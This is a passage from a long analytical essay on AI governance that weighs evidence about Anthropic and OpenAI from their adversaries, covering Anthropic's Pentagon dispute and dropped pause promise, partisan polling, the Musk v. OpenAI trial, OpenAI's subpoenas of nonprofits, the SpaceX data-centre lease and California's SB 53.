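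The refusal is therefore moderately good evidence for the narrow conclusion that Anthropic will keep a published limit when a powerful customer demands that Anthropic drop it. But Michael testified that in December Anthropic had proposed letting the Pentagon call for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was defending its right to decide on exceptions as well as the limit itself.

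### The pause promise

The policy that Anthropic changed on 24 February, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dealt with a different danger. It was first published in September 2023 and was meant to prevent increasingly capable models from causing catastrophes, for example by helping people make biological weapons. It set safeguards for each level of capability. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

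Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP drops the promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

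In place of the promise, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it is going ahead with its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". If a competitor has better safeguards, Anthropic commits to matching them if it can do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a dangerous level, because declaring that it had could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

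The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the original policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer approaching a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because the company had let the promise seem more binding than it was and had not corrected the impression. Their complaint is about Anthropic's honesty, and the Pentagon dispute provides little evidence about that.

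Williams and Freund gave their own views on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Their view was negative at first. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny that a worrying risk report will not. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

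They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise that the company would use a footnote to avoid keeping. They also valued the risk reports, although Anthropic largely evaluates itself in them. The evaluator METR has since reviewed part of one. But they pointed out that if solving the problem requires collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

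The change is better evidence than the refusal of whether Anthropic will keep a commitment that slows it down while its rivals continue. Stopping development could have lost the company its place among the leading labs, which is worth far more than a defence contract. It gave up the commitment to pause but kept the one that put only part of its revenue at risk. Anthropic announced the change openly and before any pause was due, so its defenders can fairly say it did not break the promise. Still, such a promise has limited value if the company withdraws it when keeping it begins to look damaging to its business.

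### How the press covered the two events

Semafor reported the policy change on 25 February in a short item saying that Anthropic had dropped its pledge. It quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger and did not mention the exception in the footnote. Readers would have thought both the promise and its withdrawal were more dramatic than they were.

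In her column of 5 March, Goldman treated both events as signs that AI safety depends on a few rival executives and officials. She gave the policy change one sentence and the feud most of the column. Sanders and Schneier argued that Anthropic's moral image was partly marketing, but did not mention the policy change, though it would have helped their case.

A few articles are not enough to measure the coverage as a whole, but the dispute probably attracted more of it because it had a deadline, a president's insults and new lawsuits, while the policy change required readers to understand a long document about hypothetical models. Hegseth delivered the ultimatum on 24 February, the same day as the policy change. Since the ultimatum came from him, the shared date is not evidence that Anthropic used one story to hide the other. The change conceded nothing to the Pentagon, because the RSP did not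 govern surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Whatever caused the difference in attention, it makes Anthropic's adversaries a less reliable guide to its trustworthiness. The refusal had a famous opponent and was easy to judge, but someone who judges Anthropic by its adversaries would overlook the policy change because it had no such opponent.

### What the polls can show

The dispute seems to have turned partisan between two polls taken two weeks apart. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February. Large majorities of both parties agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Between 8 and 12 March, Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters whether they sided with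 Anthropic or with Hegseth, and published the results as *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Nearly four in five Democrats chose Anthropic, but only one in seven Republicans did.

| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Companies have a responsibility to set limits | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| 25 February | Companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance | 58% | 43% | 15 |
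| 25 February | Penalising Anthropic is overreach (only people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| 25 February | Government should not use emergency laws to force companies to comply | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| 8–12 March | Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Hegseth's name may have widened the gap from 8 points to 64, since politicians' names polarised opinion on policies in Nicholson's experiments. But the polls also asked about different things. Someone can believe that companies should set limits and still think Anthropic set the wrong ones, or that a company that has taken defence money should accept the customer's terms. Several Trump voters in the March poll said roughly that.

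In the February poll, taken on a single day, the gap rose from 8 points on a general principle to 28 on the use of government power against companies. The choice of questions could therefore explain at least some of the difference between the two polls, even if opinion did not change.

The samples also differed: one covered all adults and the other registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely. Between the two polls, Trump attacked the company, Hegseth designated it and the war in Iran began. In February, 56% of people had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The March question also gave each side's argument, describing Anthropic's rules as a way to prevent misuse and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence. Any of these differences could have affected the answers.

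Neither poll asked whether Anthropic was honest or competent. The annual Axios Harris survey of company reputations came somewhat closer in May. Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 prominent companies, and that its scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point. OpenAI ranked 68th and scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024.

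If people adopted their party's quarrels, Anthropic should have had the wide gap. Perhaps they kept their opinion of the company separate from their opinion of one dispute, or judged it mostly by its products. Its relations with the government had also improved by then, after the discussions about Mythos. Or two effects may have cancelled out. Republicans had warmed to most AI companies since Trump took office, and his attack may have kept them from warming to Anthropic, in which case the one-point gap hides a real effect of the feud. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the 64-point gap in March didn't measure partisan trust in the company.

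### Critics who disagree with one another

By the autumn Anthropic had critics in almost every political camp. Trump's allies attacked it for its politics and its warnings about AI. In September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. It tied Amodei to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charity and has long worried about AI, and portrayed the movement as a cult that put "shrimp over families". Amodei denies being a member. The midterm elections were approaching, and sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil. The memo is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic treats its customers or tests its models.

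Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a better argument for the same side. Writing for a Trump-aligned institute, he argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. This objection would apply equally to a supplier with no politics. He accepted that Anthropic may criticise the government and decline its business.

Nvidia clashed with Anthropic over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In the summer Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so its position was predictable. Google and OpenAI signed although they depend on selling access to closed models, which might make their support more persuasive,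 but they gave up little by signing and it isolated a competitor. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and that the less capable ones were "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, an issue in which Nvidia also has an obvious commercial interest.

In the summer of 2026, Michael said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter" than Anthropic. Criticism from the left was almost the reverse. In Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Davis examined the trust that will choose most of the company's board. One of its four current trustees, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Davis saw this as a sign that Anthropic, effective altruism and the security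 establishment were merging.

Advocates of a pause in AI development complain that Anthropic abandoned its promise to stop and continues to build more powerful models. They want it to be more cautious, while the memo's author thinks it spreads needless alarm. Anthropic did join more than 1,100 AI employees in a petition asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, but supporting a collective slowdown is a much smaller commitment than stopping on its own. Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab, has also attacked the company.

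Anthropic's critics are raising different questions. Davis asks who controls the company, Thayer asks whether the military can depend on it, Nvidia's coalition asks what the law should allow, and advocates of a pause ask whether it should be building these models at all. Anthropic could be wrong on some or all of these questions, so anger from both sides doesn't show that it has found a sensible middle, though companies in this position often say it does.

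For the same reason, an observer can't multiply the critics' likelihood ratios as if the critics were all witnesses to one event. Davis's charge depends on who the trustees are and what they do, and the company answers part of it in its prospectus. Checking the complaint about the pause requires comparing successive versions of the RSP. Thayer's concern depends on whether a supplier could interrupt a military operation. Lin had evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot switch off a model after delivering it.

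## Elon Musk as an adversary of OpenAI and of Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's critics wanted something from Anthropic itself, but Elon Musk was also fighting its largest competitor, OpenAI, which he had helped to found. In February 2026 he was attacking both companies. By July he was still in conflict with OpenAI but called Anthropic the leader in AI, and his company SpaceX was renting Anthropic a data centre for more than a billion dollars a month. Because the same man opposed both companies, comparing the two cases makes it easier to tell how much of his hostility came from their conduct and how much from his own position.

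### A lawsuit that came too late

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he started a competing lab, xAI, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused them of breaching a charitable trust by starting to pursue profit without his knowledge, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages.

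The damages would have gone to charity, but losing $150 billion and its chief executive would have made OpenAI a much weaker competitor to Musk's company, xAI. OpenAI called the suit sour grapes, meant to help xAI. It said that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have sole control. A competitor with a grudge might well have sued whether or not OpenAI had broken a promise, so the suit alone was very weak evidence that it had.

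Musk's evidence was strong enough for his case to go to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said at a January 2026 hearing that jurors would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company. The jurors never decided that question because they found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The nine jurors reached this verdict on 18 May, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, and about two hours of deliberation. It was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

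The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). A late claim fails whether it is true or false, so the verdict provides little evidence about whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Both sides have described the verdict as if it settled more than the deadline. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", though no court has found this. OpenAI says on a web page about Musk that the jury found against him "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks", without mentioning the deadline.

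Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win because whether he sued in time is a question of fact. In late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). OpenAI says on its page that "the court" has affirmed the verdict, which may mean only that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

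In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a federal judge dismissed the suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets. This ruling is more informative about OpenAI than the jury's verdict because it addressed the accusation itself. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI had appealed.

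### Evidence from an interested opponent

Musk's lawsuit let him demand OpenAI's documents and question its leaders under oath. Other people can now examine what his lawyers obtained, whatever his motives were.

Several witnesses testified that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023. They lost their seats when he returned a few days later, so they have a reason to want the firing to look justified. But they had worked with Altman, they faced penalties for lying under oath, and the board fired him before Musk sued. Their testimony is therefore much better evidence about Altman's candour than Musk's accusations. However, it concerns how he dealt with his directors and cannot show what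 he promised Musk years earlier.

Altman testified in turn that Musk's attempts to gain more control of OpenAI had worried him. OpenAI was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people, and Altman said one reason for starting it was that its founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Altman had as much interest in the outcome as Musk did, so his testimony also needs checking against other evidence.

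Some of that evidence comes from notes and a private journal that Brockman kept in 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained and quoted in court filings. Four months before the verdict, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) set the quotations beside longer extracts. In one case, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the notes of the call, Musk says they must work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". Both are kinds of for-profit company, so the full sentence supports OpenAI's claim that Musk had accepted a for-profit structure.

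The entries from that November look worse for OpenAI. Brockman wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as worry about concealment. OpenAI says Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, which is the more natural reading of the sentence. But Brockman also imagined a fight over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk, and wrote that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The longer extract makes that only slightly less damaging. OpenAI answers that nobody lied, because Brockman and his colleagues never accepted the terms on which Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. It adds that when Musk left in 2018, he supported their plan to raise billions of dollars.

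Brockman wrote these words more than six years before the lawsuit, so Musk cannot have invented them, but an opponent can choose the worst ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a damning-looking sentence appears on 1% of the pages in an honest founder's journal and 3% of the pages in a dishonest founder's. Finding one on a page picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of dishonesty. But a lawyer who searches 100 pages has a 63% chance of finding such a sentence in the honest journal and a 95% chance in the dishonest one, so finding at least one has a ratio of only 1.5. Reading the surrounding pages would help correct for this, as would remembering that OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish.

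People with no connection to Musk are now reading the same material. In March a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give parts of the journal to newspapers and authors who are suing it for copyright infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* reported a similar order for deposition transcripts from Musk's case. The copyright plaintiffs have their own reasons to make OpenAI look bad, but they are looking for different things than Musk was and would gain nothing by protecting him.

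Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Whichever side's lawyer drew this out, it shows his financial interest in the company and is a reason to check his account of the restructuring as carefully as Musk's.

Evidence against either Musk or Altman did not clear the other. Halfway through the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported the journalist Max Chafkin's view that both sides seemed to be surrendering the "moral high ground". Musk's desire to control OpenAI himself was a reason to doubt his motives, but not a reason to think Altman more truthful.

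### OpenAI's search for Musk's allies

In 2025, while the case was heading for trial, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October article, named six: Encode, Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI suspected that Musk or Meta, which also develops AI models, was behind some of its critics.

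Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, had given OpenAI the clearest reason to subpoena it by filing an amicus brief (an outsider's advice to a court) that supported some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. Encode had also worked on SB 53, a California AI transparency bill. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, Fortune).

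Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and was among the first outside groups to support Musk in court. He thought it strange for a safety organisation to take Musk's side, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called subpoenas a routine way to find out. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, complained in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the groups kept evading questions about who funded them.

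It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was secretly paying its critics. California's insurers paid for misleading leaflets in 1988, and a competitor could do something similar. OpenAI had also filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment, so evidence of secret payments would have been relevant to the case.

OpenAI's demands went well beyond that question. Kwon published the nine requests to Encode, and *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is hostile to OpenAI, reproduced them in full. Five concerned Musk's involvement with Encode or its campaigns, in some cases along with Meta's. A sixth concerned a February 2025 bid to buy OpenAI, which Musk had reportedly tried to get Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to join. In the other three, which did not depend on any link to a competitor, OpenAI asked for the names of all Encode's funders, all Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance,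 and all its documents about SB 53 and the bill's potential impact on OpenAI. Kwon said that lawyers normally start with "all" and negotiate from there, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, disputed that this was routine. He pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case. He said three of the other groups had filed none. They had all campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Page had an interest too, since he had worked with several of the groups on one of those campaigns, but anyone can check his claims about who filed what.

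The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. (Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but he did so publicly and before OpenAI existed.) Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded the Midas Project.

The Midas Project is a particularly poor fit for the theory. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Kwon found it suspicious that the group was so new when it joined the campaign against the restructuring. Johnston replied in October 2025 that it was 19 months old, which puts its founding in about March 2024. Musk first sued that year, so the timing is consistent with Kwon's suspicion,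 but many people started AI groups in 2024 without Musk's help.

OpenAI used a variant of the adversary cue when it saw a nonprofit on the same side as Musk and thought worse of the nonprofit. That inference is weaker the more people would have opposed the restructuring anyway. Besides Musk, its critics included former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups, according to *What OpenAI told California’s attorney general*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose, with invented figures, that Musk secretly funds 5 of 100 groups concerned with AI, that all 5 oppose the restructuring, and that 80% of the other 95 do as well. Musk then funds 5 of the 81 groups that oppose it, so learning that a group opposes the restructuring raises the chance that he funds it from 5% to only about 6%.

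A strong enough suspicion can make a coincidence look like confirmation. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, and OpenAI took the name as a sign of a connection to Musk, who runs Tesla. The couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

The subpoenas established very little. Encode told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said he heard nothing more. Kwon said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. Kwon also said that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk or Meta funded or directed the groups' campaigns. Its web page about Musk refers to reports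 of a smear campaign run by his intermediaries and to evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. Even if both are true, they don't connect these nonprofits to either man. OpenAI's failure to find anything doesn't completely clear the groups either, since Encode produced no records.

Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news of the subpoena spread, and suggested that making a group uninsurable is one way to restrict its speech. Page called the legal costs "an effective tax on criticism". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* listed the subpoenas among the things unsettling nonprofit leaders. These effects do not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers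 and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure that would be any better.

One of the more persuasive critics was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who could not plausibly be accused of wanting Musk to win. He wrote that he might be risking his career by speaking up, but that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

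Even if there had been proof that Musk funded Encode, its criticisms would still have needed to be judged on their merits. Calvin's charge that OpenAI tried to weaken SB 53, for instance, rests largely on a letter that OpenAI sent to the governor's office and a former policy researcher made public. A reader can compare that letter with OpenAI's statement that it did not oppose the bill, without knowing who funds Encode.

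### Musk changes his mind about Anthropic

Musk's opinion of Anthropic changed much faster than his opinion of OpenAI. The remarks below come mostly from a chronology in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* (2026).

| Date | Musk on Anthropic | Musk's dealings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes" | Owned a competing lab, xAI |
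| February 2026 | Its models are "misanthropic and evil" | Same, as Anthropic raised $30 billion |
| March 2026 | "Is there a more hypocritical company than Anthropic?" | SpaceX, now xAI's owner, was weeks from filing to go public |
| 6 May 2026 | "No one set off my evil detector" | SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre |
| 10 July 2026 | "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic" | SpaceX was collecting the rent |

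The data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX disclosed the terms on 20 May in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing power at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity increases (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) bases its headline figure on the full three years, but either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is never committed to much more than three months' rent, or $3.75 billion.

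In February Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data "at massive scale" and of hating Western civilisation. Over the next three months Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, fought the Pentagon, won an early court ruling and grew very quickly. None of this bears on his accusations. These events could not change whether Anthropic had stolen training data, and Anthropic announced no change in Claude's values that would have answered the complaint about Western civilisation.

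Musk's explanation was that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic the week before the deal and found them highly competent and anxious to do the right thing. Meeting people is a legitimate reason to revise an opinion, and he may have been sincere. But Anthropic badly needed the computing power he was selling. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annual rate of eighty-fold in the first quarter, which left it short. Its leaders therefore had a strong reason to be agreeable, and Musk could hardly have learned where its training data came from in a few days of meetings.

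Musk's interests had changed much more. SpaceX had taken over xAI, and on 1 April it filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). Colossus 1 was built to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, but Grok did not have enough users to fill it. One analyst put Grok's revenue at less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic's rent, at the full rate, comes to $15 billion a year. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) noted that the lease also spared SpaceX a possible write-down of several billion dollars on unused chips just before going public. Axios cited a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though low demand may not have been the only cause.

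Musk's praise in May is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's trustworthiness, about as weak as his abuse in February. A competitor would have attacked Anthropic, and a company renting it idle chips for $15 billion a year would have praised it, whether or not it was honest. Anyone who trusted Anthropic more because of Musk's hostility in February should, by the same reasoning, have trusted it less in May, although its character had not visibly changed.

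His statement in July is a little more informative. He called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" two days after releasing a competing model, Grok 4.5, and sellers don't usually praise a competitor's product when they launch their own. But Anthropic was also his tenant, and its success helped it pay him rent. The claim was easy to check without relying on him, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked three Anthropic models above every other company's. He was also praising the quality of Anthropic's models rather than its trustworthiness, and he did not withdraw his accusation about training data.

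The lease matters more than Musk's compliments because it makes Anthropic dependent on him. In May he wrote that SpaceX could take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg found no such clause in the press release and could not tell whether the contract had one. Musk hardly needs one, since he can end the lease on 90 days' notice. In July, when someone on X suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting it off, he answered that he would never do so in a way that hurt it badly. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and said that the doubt was mostly about Musk, who "can change his mind". Anthropic also now has a reason to be careful about criticising safety at Musk's lab, so its praise or silence would be weaker evidence of what it thinks of the lab.

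### Two minus signs

Ben Pouladian, a technology analyst quoted by Axios, summed up the deal on X with the words "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner", the shared enemy being Altman. This is an example of Heider's rule of signs, under which two negative relations among three people are balanced only if the third is positive. Musk and Altman are hostile to each other, and so are Altman and Amodei. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and in February he accused OpenAI of lying about its Pentagon deal. The relation between Musk and Amodei was also negative in February, so the pattern was unbalanced. It became balanced in May, when that relation turned positive.

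The rule gets the direction of the change right. It may also partly explain Musk's choice of tenant. He announced the lease in the second week of his trial against OpenAI, when helping Altman's main competitor must have had some appeal. He would probably have been less willing to help OpenAI with a chip shortage.

The shared-adversary explanation does much worse on the timing of the deal. Musk had been suing Altman since 2024, and Amodei had broken with OpenAI years before that. Both conflicts were already under way during the months when Musk's remarks about Anthropic were getting harsher. The new factors in the spring were a coming share sale, a half-empty data centre and a customer that could pay for it. Those factors explain the deal's date and price, and someone who knows them learns little more from the two conflicts.

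The rule would also have fit the opposite outcome. If Musk had kept calling Anthropic evil, people could have said that he disliked all his competitors, and Heider allowed that three people can be mutual enemies. Because the rule fits either outcome, applying it afterwards only restates who is on good terms with whom.

The two explanations do lead to different predictions. If Musk and Amodei get along because they both dislike Altman, Musk should cool towards Anthropic if he and Altman settle their quarrel. If the reason is the rent, he should cool when Anthropic finds cheaper chips elsewhere, or when Grok attracts enough users to need Colossus 1 again.

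## AI companies' endorsements and campaign money in California and New York

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California bill to regulate companies like itself, and it later gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour such rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund an opposing group. Sam Bankman-Fried had also asked for regulation while misusing his customers' money, and he gave up very little by supporting a bill. How much we can infer about Anthropic from its support depends on how much the rules would cost it and its competitors.

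### California's disclosure law

The bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and most of its duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), these large developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
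- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also forbids misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report them. But it sets no safety standard that a model has to meet, and a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

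The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), lists the bill's supporters and opponents. Encode, the policy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, was one of the sponsors. Unions, children's advocates, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other business groups opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

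Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already weakened it to meet objections. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The last changes came on 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Amodei said much the same in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The endorsement was useful to Wiener because Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. Wiener told KQED that it can be hard to tell what position AI companies will take on safety, but never with Anthropic. That was generous, since in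 the same article Amodei admitted to "mixed feelings" about Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic had given SB 1047 only qualified support, after helping to shape its revisions.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was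 replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Some commentators took the attack as a compliment to Anthropic. Lee (2025) attributed it to the company's principles in the headline *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor and prominent Democratic donor, also defended the company. Neither Sacks's hostility nor Hoffman's support settles whether the charge is true. Sacks had reasons to be biased, since he invests in startups and served an administration that opposed state AI laws, but people could check his claim that the rules Anthropic wanted would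 hurt startups.

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

The text of the law mostly supports him. The disclosure rules don't apply to a startup that doesn't train a frontier model. A startup that does train one, but earns less than $500 million, must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Contrary to Sacks, the trade associations objected that the bill demanded too little of small developers, and they cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. They may have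 wanted to spread the burden or to make the bill harder to pass, but they described the bill more accurately than Sacks did.

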